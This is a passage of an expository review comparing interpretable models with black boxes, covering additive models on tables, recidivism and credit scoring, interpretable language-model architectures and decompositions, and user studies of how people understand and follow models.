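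Additive models seem to have more trouble predicting numbers than labels. In the paper with the bike-rental example, XGBoost, a black box that adds up many decision trees, beat a plain additive model on 12 of 14 tables with numerical outcomes but only 5 of 10 with labels. One possible reason is that a predicted label is correct as long as the model's total falls on the right side of a threshold, whereas every error in a predicted number counts.

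Researchers' incentives affect these comparisons too. Rudin complains that journals and conferences reject papers that report small gains, which encourages researchers to tune their own method carefully and competing methods poorly. She had black boxes in mind, but researchers who propose new additive models, including several cited here, have the same incentive.

### Can anyone read a term for every pair?

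A table with *n* columns has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs of columns, each with its own surface. Ten columns give 45 surfaces, which a patient person could look through. One of Selbæk and Hammer's tables, used for detecting spam, has 57 columns and would need 1,596. At one minute each, reading them would take more than 26 hours, and the reader would still have to work out how they combine. On a table that wide, a model that includes every pair is interpretable only in the weak sense that a person can inspect each part.

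Dimitriadis and colleagues show plots for four tables and find that the shapes make sense. They also find some curves and surfaces that bend sharply where there are no data, including one that relates footballers' heights to their contract release clauses. The plots mark where the training data lie, so a careful reader can tell which bends to ignore.

Even a few surfaces can be hard to use. An explainable boosting machine for the bicycle data spreads the effect of the hour over one curve and seven surfaces, so the predicted change in rentals between 8 a.m. and 10 a.m. on a working day depends on the other columns. For the middle 90% of working-day records, the predicted fall ranges from 257 to 430 rentals.

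*Interpretability-by-Design* proposes using only curves but giving a column several of them, with short conditions that determine which one applies. The hour gets one curve for working days and another for days off, so the planner can read off a fall of 353 for any working day. In a test, 25 people answered 54% of questions about the hour correctly with these curves and 34% with the pair surfaces. Everyone saw the two models in the same order, so practice may explain part of the difference.

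The same paper measures how accuracy changes as the model becomes harder to read. These are medians for tables with numerical outcomes on which XGBoost beat the plain additive model:

| Most conditions on any curve | Interactions to read | Share of the gap to XGBoost closed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.9 | 17% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 37% |
| 3 | 9.6 | 49% |

This trade-off between accuracy and readability is real and, unlike DARPA's chart, based on data. But it applies to one family of models on tables chosen because the black box was more accurate, so it does not show that every table has such a trade-off.

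### Predictions where the training data run out

Models are often used on cases unlike their training data, a problem known as *distribution shift*. Dimitriadis and colleagues tested one form of it by removing a connected region from the middle of a table, training models on the rest, and testing them on the removed region. They used a search program to choose regions that were hard for a simple model to predict. The relationship between the columns and the outcome was the same in training and testing.

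They compared their additive model with LightGBM, a black box built from many decision trees, using *R*², the share of the variation in the outcome that a model explains. A perfect model scores 1, always guessing the average scores 0, and anything worse than that is negative. Here are four of the tables:

| Table | Additive, ordinary test | Additive, missing region | LightGBM, ordinary test | LightGBM, missing region |
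|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concrete strength | 0.934 | 0.750 | 0.909 | 0.478 |
| Treasury | 0.995 | 0.904 | 0.992 | −0.275 |
| Bias-correction-r | 0.924 | 0.111 | 0.933 | 0.748 |
| cpu-small | 0.977 | −231.8 | 0.979 | −5.5 |

The additive model's score fell by less than LightGBM's on 18 of the 22 tables in the final comparison. On average, it fell by 0.247 less. If the additive model had no real advantage, the probability of an average this favourable would be 0.006 by one test and 0.023 by another. Two tables account for more than half of the total advantage, and the median advantage is only about 0.12.

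Dimitriadis and colleagues started with 40 tables and dropped 18 after seeing the results. They left out tables on which both models failed in the missing region, did almost perfectly there, or did poorly even on the ordinary test. Each rule is reasonable for comparing models that work at all, but together they excluded cpu-small and a similar table, cpu-act. On cpu-act, the additive model scored −111 and LightGBM −5.7. Putting those two tables back would reverse the average result.

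LightGBM can only combine values it learned from the training data, which limits how wrong it can be in regions without data. The additive model's products of curves may reach extreme values there. So although the additive model seems to lose less accuracy in typical cases, it can fail much more badly. For an engineer concerned mainly with the worst case, this experiment supports the additive model only if a check is added for inputs far from the training data.

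### Pretrained models for tables

Most methods train from scratch on each table. TabPFN is instead *pretrained* on a large number of artificial tables. Given the labelled and unlabelled rows of a new table, it predicts the missing outcomes with no further training. Its calculations are as opaque as those of other large neural networks.

*Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models* (Jia, Singh and colleagues, 2026) ranked six models on tables with numerical outcomes, fewer than 2,000 rows and fewer than ten columns.

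| Model | Average rank (1 is best) |
|---|---|
| TabPFN | 1.63 |
| Explainable boosting machine, four interaction terms | 2.26 |
| XGBoost | 3.30 |
| Linear regression | 4.33 |
| Additive model with smooth curves, same four terms | 4.65 |
| Decision tree | 4.78 |

TabPFN, a black box, ranked ahead of the explainable boosting machine, which ranked ahead of XGBoost. Without TabPFN, these results would suggest that an interpretable model loses nothing on small tables. TabPFN has therefore probably widened the gap on tables like these, but average ranks cannot show by how much. These ranks also do not measure performance on large tables. A later version, TabPFN-2.5, accepts up to 50,000 rows and 2,000 columns.

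TabPFN also contributed to the additive model's rank. Jia and colleagues first fitted TabPFN to each table, then used a post hoc method to find which columns it combined, and added the four most frequent combinations to the additive model as terms. This helped more than the standard way of choosing pairs. However, some of these terms may combine three columns, which makes them harder to plot than pairs.

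### Three rules and a secret score

Rudin's confidence in interpretable models comes partly from her own projects. The best known concerns COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use to estimate whether someone will be arrested again after release. It uses more than 130 factors. Rudin sets it against this list of rules, which a program called CORELS learned from records in Broward County, Florida:

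- If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest within two years.
- Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
- Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
- Otherwise, predict no arrest.

CORELS searches for the list with the lowest value of

share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

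When λ is 0.01, an extra rule is worth adding only if it reduces the error rate by at least 1 percentage point. The program can prove that no other list does better by this measure, and on the Florida records it finished in under a minute.

According to Rudin, the three rules and COMPAS make each kind of error at similar rates on the Florida data, though her essay gives no figures. This is a strong argument against paying for a secret score. It is weaker evidence about complicated models, because COMPAS is secret rather than complicated. Experts designed it by hand, and Rudin says it would count as interpretable if its owner published it. She also cites more relevant studies, in which interpretable and standard machine learning methods were about equally accurate at predicting reoffending, under many definitions of reoffending. We would expect this result from the noise argument.

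COMPAS is also exposed to typing mistakes, which benchmarks on clean records don't measure. If each of its 130 factors has a 1% chance of being entered wrongly, about 73% of forms will contain at least one mistake. The three rules require only age, sex and prior offences, so there are fewer entries to get wrong.

Credit scoring allows a better comparison with complicated models. In a 2018 competition, the credit-scoring company FICO told entrants to build a black box and then explain it. Rudin's group submitted an additive model instead and won a prize. She reports that interpretable models and black boxes were equally accurate on FICO's data.

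### What the New York power grid project adds

Rudin also worked on a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid. The records included free-text repair tickets, accounts of cables going back to the 1890s, and reports from a new programme of manhole inspections. On one fixed version of the data, the performance of different algorithms differed by at most 1%. Rudin says that interpreting the results and reprocessing the data brought much larger improvements. The team corrected problems in the records and discovered that some of its assumptions about how the data arose were false. The most accurate models it found were small and used meaningful columns that the team had built during this work.

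A fixed benchmark cannot capture this effect because it gives every model the same columns and doesn't allow changes to them. Suppose an interpretable model's curve shows that the oldest cables hardly ever fail, which leads an engineer to discover that clerks recorded unknown installation dates as 1890. Correcting the dates would improve every model trained on the new table, including the black boxes. A benchmark that used only the corrected table would not show that the interpretable model had led to the correction.

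To measure the effect, researchers would have to compare teams instead of models. Every team would get the same raw records and the same amount of time, but some would use interpretable models and others would use black boxes with post hoc explanations. The researchers would then test each team's final model on new cases. The New York project made no such comparison, so nobody knows what a team with black boxes would have found. It might have noticed many of the same faults, since Breiman's forest identified more useful variables in the hepatitis records than logistic regression did.

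The account comes from someone who took part in the project, and it includes no figure for the later gains. The grid's records were also unusually messy, so cleaning them may have helped more than it would elsewhere. The project shows that interpretability can improve accuracy by improving the data, but a single case can't show how often that happens or how large the gain usually is.

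## Experiments on language models

An additive model can come close to a black box's performance on many tabular datasets, but nobody has built a fully interpretable language model that performs nearly as well as the leading ones. A *language model* predicts the next token in a text, where a token is a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) use the term *interpretability gap* for the difference between what AI models can do and what people understand about how they do it. They warn that this gap may widen as models grow.

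Researchers therefore can't look for an interpretable model that matches the best black box, as they do with digits. Instead, they ask what they must give up for each gain in interpretability. They can fix the amount of computing and measure how much worse the interpretable model predicts, or fix the quality of the predictions and measure how much extra computing it needs.

### Loss and circuits

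Developers first train a language model on a large body of text, a stage known as pretraining. The *pretraining loss* measures how badly the model predicts that kind of text:

loss = average of −ln(probability the model gave to the token that came next)

A token that the model gave a probability of 50% adds 0.69 to the sum, and a token it gave 5% adds 3.0. A loss of 2.71 corresponds to a typical probability of about 6.7%. Loss is a better measure than accuracy for language, because often several tokens could come next.

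In a language model, a *circuit* is the part needed for a particular task, such as closing a bracket. Training image networks to form clusters made their circuits smaller, and researchers have tried a much stricter restriction on language models.

### Transformers with most weights set to zero

Nearly all leading language models are *transformers*. These networks alternate between *attention* layers, which copy information from earlier tokens to later ones, and layers that process each token separately. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on Python code while forcing most of their weights to be zero. A zero weight is a missing connection, so each unit connects to only a few others. This makes it harder for the model to spread one concept over many units.

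After every training step, the program kept only the largest weights in each weight matrix and set the rest to zero. It gradually reduced the number it kept, usually over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. The researchers also allowed only a quarter of the units to be active at once.

They then wrote 20 simple tasks, each with two possible answers. In one, the code opens a string with a single or double quotation mark and the model has to close it with the same kind. To find the circuit for a task, a program gives every unit an on/off switch and adjusts the switches to minimise

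error on the task + penalty × number of units left on

A switched-off unit stays at its average value over the training text, so it carries no information about the current input. The researchers looked for the smallest circuit that reached a fixed level of performance, roughly an 86% probability for the right answer, and counted its connections.

Circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than circuits in ordinary, or *dense*, models with similar pretraining loss. The model did badly on the task when the researchers removed the circuit and kept everything else.

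Gao and colleagues found a trade-off between circuit size and loss in models of a fixed total size. Setting more weights to zero shrank the circuits but raised the loss. When they made the model larger and kept the number of nonzero weights the same, both the loss and the circuits improved. In a larger model, the same number of connections can be selected from more possible ones. Selecting connections well also let logic-gate networks recognize digits with far fewer gates.

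### Closing quotes and counting brackets

The circuit for quotation marks has 12 units and nine connections. One unit in the first layer responds to an opening quotation mark of either kind. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. An attention layer then uses the first unit to find the opening mark and the second to copy its type to the end of the string. The circuit's four main components have only 41 connections in total, counting those outside the circuit, so someone might have been able to work out what they do without knowing the task in advance.

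A second circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It averages an "open bracket" signal over all the text so far and checks whether the result exceeds a threshold. Gao and colleagues realised that this method should fail on long lists, where many other tokens dilute the average. The model did start closing long nested lists with a single bracket, and dense models of similar ability made the same mistake. The researchers could also make the sparse model err by putting an unmatched bracket in a comment before the list.

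That prediction is stronger evidence of understanding than the circuit's small size, because a wrong account of the circuit would probably have predicted the wrong failure. But the researchers studied only three circuits this way. They chose ones that looked simple, and each took about a day. The bracket circuit was also harder to isolate. Its six main channels have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and the parts left out of the description have another 1,217.

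### What sparse weights cost

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of similar ability. Some of this difference comes from hardware. An Nvidia H100 chip can do about 989 trillion operations a second with the circuits built for multiplying dense blocks of numbers, but only about 60 trillion with the rest of the chip. A sparse model's zeros are scattered through those blocks, so a program must either multiply by the zeros anyway or use the slower part of the chip. Better programs could narrow the difference, but Gao and colleagues argue that even specially designed chips could not eliminate it.

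The method also becomes difficult beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. The researchers aim for a sparse model as capable as GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020 with 175 billion parameters, but they think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the leading dense ones. Even at small scale, training on more text generally improved the loss but made the circuits larger, and so harder to interpret.

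Gao and colleagues also tried to use a sparse model to explain a dense one. They trained a sparse model to match the computations of an already trained dense model, along with a translator between the two at every layer. They then changed the unit in the sparse model that records the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the dense model. The dense model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. If this worked reliably, a company could keep its dense model and pay for a sparse one only to study a narrow behaviour, but the researchers call the result preliminary.

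### Explaining one weight at a time

A circuit shows what a group of weights does on one task, but the same weights may do something else on other text. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim, July 2026) tested whether a short description could identify where a single weight matters in all kinds of text.

Their program sets one weight to zero and records the places where the model's predictions change most. A separate language model reads those places and writes about 100 candidate descriptions, each a short Python function such as "the current token is *import* or *from*". To test a description, the program removes the weight everywhere, then restores it only where the description applies:

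recovery = 1 − (loss with the weight partly restored − normal loss) ÷ (loss without the weight − normal loss)

Suppose removing the weight raises the loss by 0.0010, and restoring it only where the description applies reduces that rise to 0.0002. The recovery is then 0.8. The program also does the opposite, restoring the weight only where the description does *not* apply. If that leaves a rise of 0.0009, the opposite recovery is 0.1. A description passes if its recovery is at least 0.75 and the opposite recovery is at most 0.25. It must also apply to no more than half of the text, because the description "always" would otherwise pass by recovering everything.

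Finally, the researchers tested each description on text they had not used to choose it. In the strictest test, a weight had to do reliably well on average across ten new pieces of text.

| Model | Passed on the original text | Passed on new text | Passed the strictest check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse code model from Gao and colleagues | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse story model | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
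| Dense story model | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m (dense) | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The percentages cover only nonzero weights. The two story models make the fairest comparison because they share an architecture, and the sparse one has about six times as many explained weights as the dense one. On the original text, the dense model seemed to have more than half as many explained weights as the sparse one, but the strictest check showed that most of the dense model's descriptions fit that sample only by chance.

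Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim add that the great majority of all the weights in these sparse models have an explanation, because a zero weight does nothing. This is true but not very informative, since about 99% of the weights in the code model are zero and roughly 85% of the ones that do something failed the strictest check. Some of those may have a simple role that can't be written as a test on nearby tokens, such as responding to any phrase about a person. Even the descriptions that passed cover only when a weight matters, not what it computes.

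### Sparse activity

A designer can limit how many units are active at once without restricting the weights. *Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) did this with a five-layer model trained on short children's stories. Each layer that processes tokens separately has 8,192 units, and only the eight most active can pass on their values.

A language model described each of 100 units from examples of text that activated it, then used the description to predict which of 20 new examples would also activate the unit. The interpretability score measured how well these predictions matched the unit's actual activity, and guessing would score 0.5.

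| Model | Units per layer | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse, eight units active | 8,192 | 0.866 |
| Dense, same loss | 1,024 | 0.605 |
| Dense, same width | 8,192 | 0.667 |

The dense model of equal width scores much lower, so the improvement comes from the sparsity. But the sparse model needs eight times as many units per layer to match the dense model's loss, and it must calculate all 8,192 values before it can pick the top eight.

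Korznikov and colleagues trained 35 models to see how width and sparsity trade off. By their fitted formula, a model with eight active units instead of 64 needs only about 2.3 times the width to reach the same loss. They suggest that highly sparse transformers may not have to perform worse. This goes well beyond their evidence, because the models all had the same depth and were each trained only once, on children's stories with deliberately simple vocabulary and plots.

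### Tensor transformers

Bilinear image networks, which have no activation functions, lost about 2 points of accuracy on house numbers. Logan Riggs tested the idea on language in *Tensor-Transformer Variants are Surprisingly Performant*, training four models of about 500 million parameters on web pages. A *tensor transformer* computes almost everything with sums and products, so researchers can analyse its weights with linear algebra instead of observing its responses to particular texts.

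Riggs made two changes. Many current models use a layer called SwiGLU, which multiplies two weighted sums after passing one of them through a curved function. Removing that function, which makes the layer bilinear, made practically no difference to how fast the model learned. The second change was to the attention layers, which ordinarily score how relevant each earlier token is, then use a function called softmax to turn the scores into shares that add up to 100%. Riggs replaced softmax with the product of two sets of scores, and the resulting model needed about 4% more training data to reach a loss of 3.0.

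Riggs's estimate is wider than the measurement, ranging from 15% worse than ordinary attention to 10% better. Caution is warranted because the new attention layers gave the model about 10% more parameters, and because the comparison assumes that training steps take equally long with both kinds of attention. In practice, ordinary attention ran much faster because it had specially optimised code. Tensor models also did much worse in an earlier test at a smaller size, perhaps because other researchers had tuned the settings for softmax at that size. However, the new attention should need less arithmetic on very long texts.

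Training a tensor transformer takes at most 15% longer, a tiny increase compared with the 100-fold or greater increase for sparse weights, but the gain in interpretability is also smaller. Riggs has since admitted being unable to interpret even a tensor transformer the size of GPT-2 small, a 2019 model, and finding a single language task very hard to reverse-engineer. The architecture makes more mathematical tools available, but nobody yet knows how to use them to understand the whole model. Further restrictions to make it understandable could increase training time.

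### Replacing parts of a trained model

All of these designs require training a new model. Researchers can also take an existing model and replace parts of it with more readable versions. If the predictions get worse, the readable versions have left something out. Users can avoid this drop in performance by keeping the original model and using the readable version only as an explanation. The drop then measures how much of the model's ability the explanation fails to cover. Rudin raises a similar objection to post hoc explanations.

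A *sparse autoencoder* rewrites the values inside a layer as a sum of a few patterns, or features, chosen from a large learned collection. *TRAIL-UKB* (2026) applied this to a transformer with only 2.23 million parameters that predicts entries in people's medical histories. Rewriting one layer with about 15 features per entry preserved 98.6% of the model's top predictions, and rewriting the other with about 21 preserved 98.1%. Accuracy on those entries therefore changed by less than 2 points. However, the sample included dates of birth and markers as well as illnesses, and predictions for some of these may be easier to preserve.

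Performance fell far more in a large general model. When researchers at OpenAI replaced one layer of GPT-4 with a sparse autoencoder that had 16 million features, the model performed only as well as a version trained with 10% of the computation.

*Parameter decomposition* splits up the weights instead of the values that pass between layers. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) writes each of 24 tables of weights in a 67-million-parameter model as a sum of simple components. Each component detects one pattern in its input and adds one pattern to its output. A second neural network scores how necessary each component is for each token, from 0 to 1. About 10,000 components were used in total, and about 205 of them were needed for an average token.

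| Components kept | Loss | Training computing that would give the same loss |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All components | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| All, with unnecessary ones weakened at random | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only those rated above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Only those rated above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

Loss falls slowly near the end of training, so the small increase from 2.71 to 2.72 is equivalent to losing almost a fifth of the training compute. The first decomposed version is also the least useful, because a person would have to consider every component at once. Keeping only the components rated above 0 makes the model much easier to follow, but lowers the typical probability it gives to the right token from about 6.7% to 5.3%. Even then, an opaque network selects which components to keep, much as the router did in Elazar and Taylor's mixture of linear experts.

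Bushnaq and colleagues also searched for the most damaging way to weaken the supposedly unnecessary components. They measured the change in the model's predictions by *KL divergence*, which is 0 when the predictions stay the same. It was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching and 40.2 after 320 steps, compared with about 67 when they set all the weight tables to zero. So some combinations of these components matter a great deal. They argue that an explanation doesn't have to hold up against every such attack, which seems fair, but this one fails badly under a long search.

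### Larger models

Two later groups had trouble applying the method to larger models. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, decomposed one table of weights in each of three models. They then gave a language model four texts that activated one component and one text that activated a different component, and asked it to pick the odd one out, which guessing would do 20% of the time.

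| Model | Components from Bushnaq and colleagues' method | Components from Cao and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 37% | 68% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 20% | 62% |
| Qwen-3-8B | 22% | 57% |

On the two larger models (roughly 2 billion and 8 billion parameters), the older method's components were no easier to recognise than random ones. The new method learns each component together with a feature of the model's internal values, and trains it to reproduce the output of its own table. This test measures whether the components are readable, but a readable component could still be a poor substitute for the original weights.

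In *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) also found that the original version of the older method did not reproduce the model well enough to include in their main comparison. They compared circuits only between replacements whose losses were within 0.001 of each other, so that a method couldn't get a smaller circuit just by predicting worse. Their method approximates a table of weights as the product of two tables that are mostly zeros. It worked for a single table in a model with 27 billion parameters. When all 48 tables in GPT-2 small are replaced, small errors can build up from one table to the next, so they retrained the remaining nonzero values to correct them.

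### What carries over from digits

In both fields, replacing one part of a network can have very little effect on its performance. A prototype layer barely affected the accuracy of Li and colleagues' digit network, and the rewritten layers of the medical model changed very few predictions. But these results don't show how much performance a network would lose if all of it were made readable. When Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed all four layers of a small language model and kept only the components rated above 0, the resulting model predicted text only as well as the original had after about 12% of its training.

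Readable weights can also reveal faults that ordinary tests would miss, such as the bilinear digit network's weakness to a faint mask and the sparse code model's failure on long lists.

The digit results depend heavily on having a known answer. People know what a 7 looks like, so they can tell whether a prototype of one makes sense. Gao and colleagues' tasks have the same advantage, since everyone agrees which quotation mark closes a string. For most text, nobody knows what the correct explanation of a prediction would contain. Bushnaq and colleagues' small model chooses among 50,277 tokens rather than ten digits, and its choice may depend on grammar, facts and tone at once. Gao and colleagues concede that capable models may do some complex tasks in ways that have no simple description.

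Accuracy on handwritten digits also has little room left to improve. Black boxes passed 99% on MNIST in 1998, so interpretable models have had decades to catch up. Language models, however, keep improving as developers spend more on computing. If an interpretable language model needs 100 times as much computing as a dense model to perform equally well, a competitor who spends the same budget on a dense model will stay ahead.

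This matters less for a narrow task, because training a model with 2 million parameters takes so little compute that a hospital might accept even a 1,000-fold increase. However, *TRAIL-UKB* decomposed an ordinary model, so it does not show whether a sparse model trained from scratch on the same records would predict illnesses equally well.

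## Studies of the people who use the models

Most comparisons measure accuracy on test data but judge interpretability by the form of the model. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, for instance, treats a decision tree of limited depth as simple enough to work through by hand, and a linear model as readable because each column has one weight. INSEAD Knowledge, a business school's magazine, puts the limit of human comprehension at about seven rules or nodes. These are reasonable assumptions, and some researchers have tested them by asking people to use the models.

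### Measuring understanding

In a common test called *forward simulation*, people predict what a model will output. An answer counts as correct if it matches the model's output, even when the model is wrong. *Keeping Parts Honest* (2026), a user test of a model that identifies birds, scores these predictions separately from whether people name the right bird. It points out that a person can identify a bird correctly but fail to foresee the model's mistake.

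People can also predict a model's output without understanding the model. For example, a teacher expects a pupil with poor grades to fail, and a model will often predict the same. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) therefore uses a task in which neither prior knowledge nor visual intuition helps, so people who do better than chance must have learned something about the model's rule.

Researchers can also ask people how well they understood a model, but people may misjudge this. Someone who can predict a model's output may still not make better decisions with its help, so researchers need a separate experiment to test whether the model improves decisions.

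### Predicting exam failures and house prices

In *It's Just Not That Simple* (2022), Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues compared black boxes and interpretable models on two public policy problems. The first was to predict which Portuguese pupils would fail their final year of high school, so that a school could offer tutoring to up to a quarter of pupils. The second was to predict which houses in King County, Washington, would sell for at least $645,000, so that tax assessors could choose up to a quarter of houses to inspect.

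The researchers recruited 168 people who worked in education for the first problem and 168 who worked in real estate for the second. Each person used one black box and one interpretable model, in random order. The black box was a random forest, and some people also saw SHAP diagrams for the individual case. The interpretable model was either a decision tree with a diagram or a linear regression with its formula.

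For each model, participants predicted how it would classify one pupil or house, then said which feature most affected its predictions overall. They also rated how well they understood the system and how confusing it was.

Neither task showed a statistically significant difference between black boxes and interpretable models. People were best at predicting the output of a black box, without SHAP for pupils and with it for houses. They also found the interpretable models more confusing, and this difference was significant for both problems. (The paper's discussion says that none of the four measures differed, but its own table of results contradicts this.)

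These averages hide large differences between models of the same type. Here are the results for the education problem, counting people as confused if they gave a rating of at least 4 out of 5:

| System | Found it confusing | Named the most important feature |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest without SHAP | 14 of 69 (20%) | 60 of 69 (87%) |
| Random forest with SHAP | 35 of 91 (38%) | 87 of 91 (96%) |
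| Decision tree | 22 of 83 (27%) | 65 of 83 (78%) |
| Linear regression | 41 of 77 (53%) | 72 of 77 (94%) |

More than half of the people who used the linear regression found it confusing, but nearly all could name its most important feature. Fewer of those who used the tree found it confusing, but more of them named the wrong feature. Bell and colleagues noticed that people tended to pick a feature from the top or bottom of the tree diagram, even though the instructions told them how important each feature was. For house prices, no answer got more than 30 votes from the 76 people who saw the tree, so at least 60% of them were wrong.

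Bell and colleagues suggest that extra information about a model can overload people. Confused participants were worse at predicting the model's output, except with the random forest shown without SHAP diagrams, which gave them the least information. This fits their explanation, but people may also have felt confused because they found the task hard.

### Limits of the policy experiment

Every system in this experiment, including the black boxes, showed how important each feature was overall. The random forest's display used darker rows for more important features, so a person could answer the second question without knowing anything else about the forest. The experiment suggests that a tree diagram or a formula may add little to a ranked list of features. It does not show that people understand a black box that comes with no explanation.

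The second question also confused some participants, who named the feature that mattered most for the particular pupil or house they were shown. Each person answered each question only once per model, which gave 160 answers for each type of model on each problem. With so few answers, a real difference of several percentage points could easily have gone undetected. Bell and colleagues add that they studied only two problems and that participants had nothing at stake, since the teachers were not deciding about pupils they knew.

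They also suggest that black boxes may be both the most accurate and the most explainable models. On overall accuracy, the best black box beat the best interpretable model by only about 1 point on each problem. The gap was larger for *precision* (the share of houses flagged as expensive that really were) on the quarter of houses with the highest scores, where the best black box, XGBoost, scored 85% and the best interpretable model scored 78%. But the participants used a random forest, which scored 78%, the same as the decision tree. The claim therefore rests partly on XGBoost, which nobody in the study tried to understand.

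### Apartment prices with and without the weights

The models in that experiment differed in several ways at once. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, avoided this by changing only how they presented a model. Participants estimated the prices of apartments on New York's Upper West Side with help from a linear regression. Some had a version with two features, the number of bathrooms and the floor area, and others had one with eight. Half of each group could see the weights, and the rest saw only the prediction. The two versions gave the same rounded predictions for almost every apartment in the test.

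People who saw the two weights, $350,000 per bathroom and $1,000 per square foot, were best at predicting the model's output. People who saw all eight weights were worst, even worse than those who saw none. This is compatible with a limit of about seven items, but the researchers didn't test any number of weights between two and eight.

People who could predict the model's output did not use the model better as a result. They followed the two-feature model with visible weights no more closely than the eight-feature black box, although following either one more closely would have helped. On typical apartments, the model alone was more accurate than the people who adjusted its predictions, and people with any model did better than people without one.

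The researchers also included an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model overpriced it because it adds $350,000 for each bathroom, however few bedrooms there are. People who could see the weights lowered this price *less* than people who couldn't. Three further experiments investigated why:

| Experiment | Participants | What changed | Did visible weights make people worse at correcting the price? |
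|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | First version | Yes |
| 2 | 750 | Prices were a tenth as high | Yes |
| 3 | 1,000 | People estimated each price before seeing the model | No |
| 4 | 800 | Some people got a warning about unusual apartments | Yes without the warning, no with it |

People most likely overlooked the odd layout because they were busy reading the weights. A warning drew their attention to it, and estimating the price first may have done the same. In the first two experiments, people might also have stuck too closely to their own guess of what the model would predict. That can't be the whole explanation, because the fourth experiment didn't ask for this guess and seeing the weights still made people worse at correcting the price.

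The third experiment also measured *weight of advice*, which is how far people move from their first estimate towards the model's:

weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| ÷ |model's prediction − first estimate|

Someone who starts at $800,000, sees a prediction of $1.2 million and settles on $1 million has moved halfway to the prediction, which is a weight of advice of 0.5. The average weight of advice did not differ significantly between the clear two-feature model and the eight-feature black box. Describing the black box as a human expert also made no significant difference.

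The participants were members of the public on a paid online platform, and they used one kind of model for one kind of decision. Experts, or people using a decision tree or a list of rules, might behave differently. The second experiment confirmed the main results of the first, but the same team ran it using the same apartments.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues saw from the model's weights that it would overvalue extra bathrooms, and they used this to design the unusual apartment. They note that the fault would have been harder to find with a black box. Visible weights can help an engineer look for faults in advance, even if they distract a person who is pricing one apartment.

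### How people reason with rules and weights

People do not necessarily use an interpretable model the way a computer would. *Rules or Weights?* (2026) examined this with 340 people, who made 27,600 judgements about the quality of wine or whether mushrooms were edible. They saw a model's rules, its weights or a mixture of the two. For some questions they had to say what the model would predict, and for others what change to the input would alter its prediction.

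An earlier study with 24 people identified the strategies people use. With rules, they compare features with their thresholds one at a time. With weights, some roughly estimate the total, while others look only at which features count most. To find a change that would alter the prediction, people work backwards in similar ways or choose whatever comes to mind most easily.

The researchers then wrote a program that imitates these strategies, with limits on memory and attention. It matched participants' answers better than several standard methods did, including a decision tree and a linear regression. So even people who can see a linear model's exact weights may not give the answers that exact arithmetic would.

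### How much accuracy people say they would give up

Two surveys asked people how much accuracy they would give up for a model they could understand. Both come from papers that propose using an interpretable model for some cases and a black box for the rest.

In *Transparency Promotion with Model-Agnostic Linear Competitors*, Rafique, Wang and colleagues (2020) surveyed about 70 people, mainly graduate students and online workers. Participants first learned to read a linear model that predicts whether a customer will stay with a company, then took a test in which they classified a case. The 61 who passed stated the largest loss of accuracy they would accept if they had to use an interpretable model.

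The largest group would accept a loss of accuracy of at most 5%. The paper's introduction attributes this limit to "most users", a stronger claim than its results section makes. A few people would accept no loss, and a few would choose the interpretable model however much accuracy it lost. On three of the paper's four public data sets, the interpretable models lost about 10%, more than many of these people would accept.

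Participants then chose among a black box, a linear model with the largest loss of accuracy they had said they would accept, and a combined model that used the black box for half of the cases and had half that loss. When the linear model had 15 weights instead of five, some people abandoned it, and most of those had no technical background. Almost half of the participants were willing to use a combined model. Rafique and colleagues also give an example in which combining models did not reduce accuracy. On medical records of young children, linear models handled 77.7% of cases and a random forest handled the rest. The combination was 66.4% accurate, compared with 66.0% for the forest alone.

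The other survey asked people to make choices instead of stating a limit. Pan, Wang and Hara (2020), in *Interpretable Companions for Black-Box Models*, showed 154 people, mostly students, a series of predictions about income, credit and reoffending. For each one, participants chose between a readable rule and a black box, with the estimated accuracy of both shown. Each person answered 12 questions drawn from a set of 18. The researchers discarded the responses of ten people who failed the check questions.

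About 80% of participants accepted a rule that lost up to 4% of the black box's accuracy. At 5%, about another 20% switched to the black box, but at least 30% still chose the rule when it lost 25%. These losses are relative, so if the black box is 80% accurate, a 4% loss is 3.2 percentage points and a 25% loss is 20 points. Only 18 questions covered the whole range, so the sudden drop between 4% and 5% might reflect how sensible one or two rules looked rather than a real threshold.

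People might choose differently at work. In these surveys, a wrong prediction did not lose a participant a customer or lead a court to detain the wrong person. Participants were also told how accurate each option was, which an employee using a new model may not know. And the employee may not be the one who chooses the model or suffers from its mistakes.

In the first apartment experiment, people said they were more confident in the clear two-feature model than in the eight-feature black box, by 0.25 points on a five-point scale, but they did not follow it any more closely. The difference in confidence was not significant in the second experiment. Bell and colleagues also cite research in an employment setting, where people preferred a system whose explanations made no sense to them over one with no explanations. People may therefore say they want an explanation even when it does not help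 them.

### What measured understanding does to the accuracy gap

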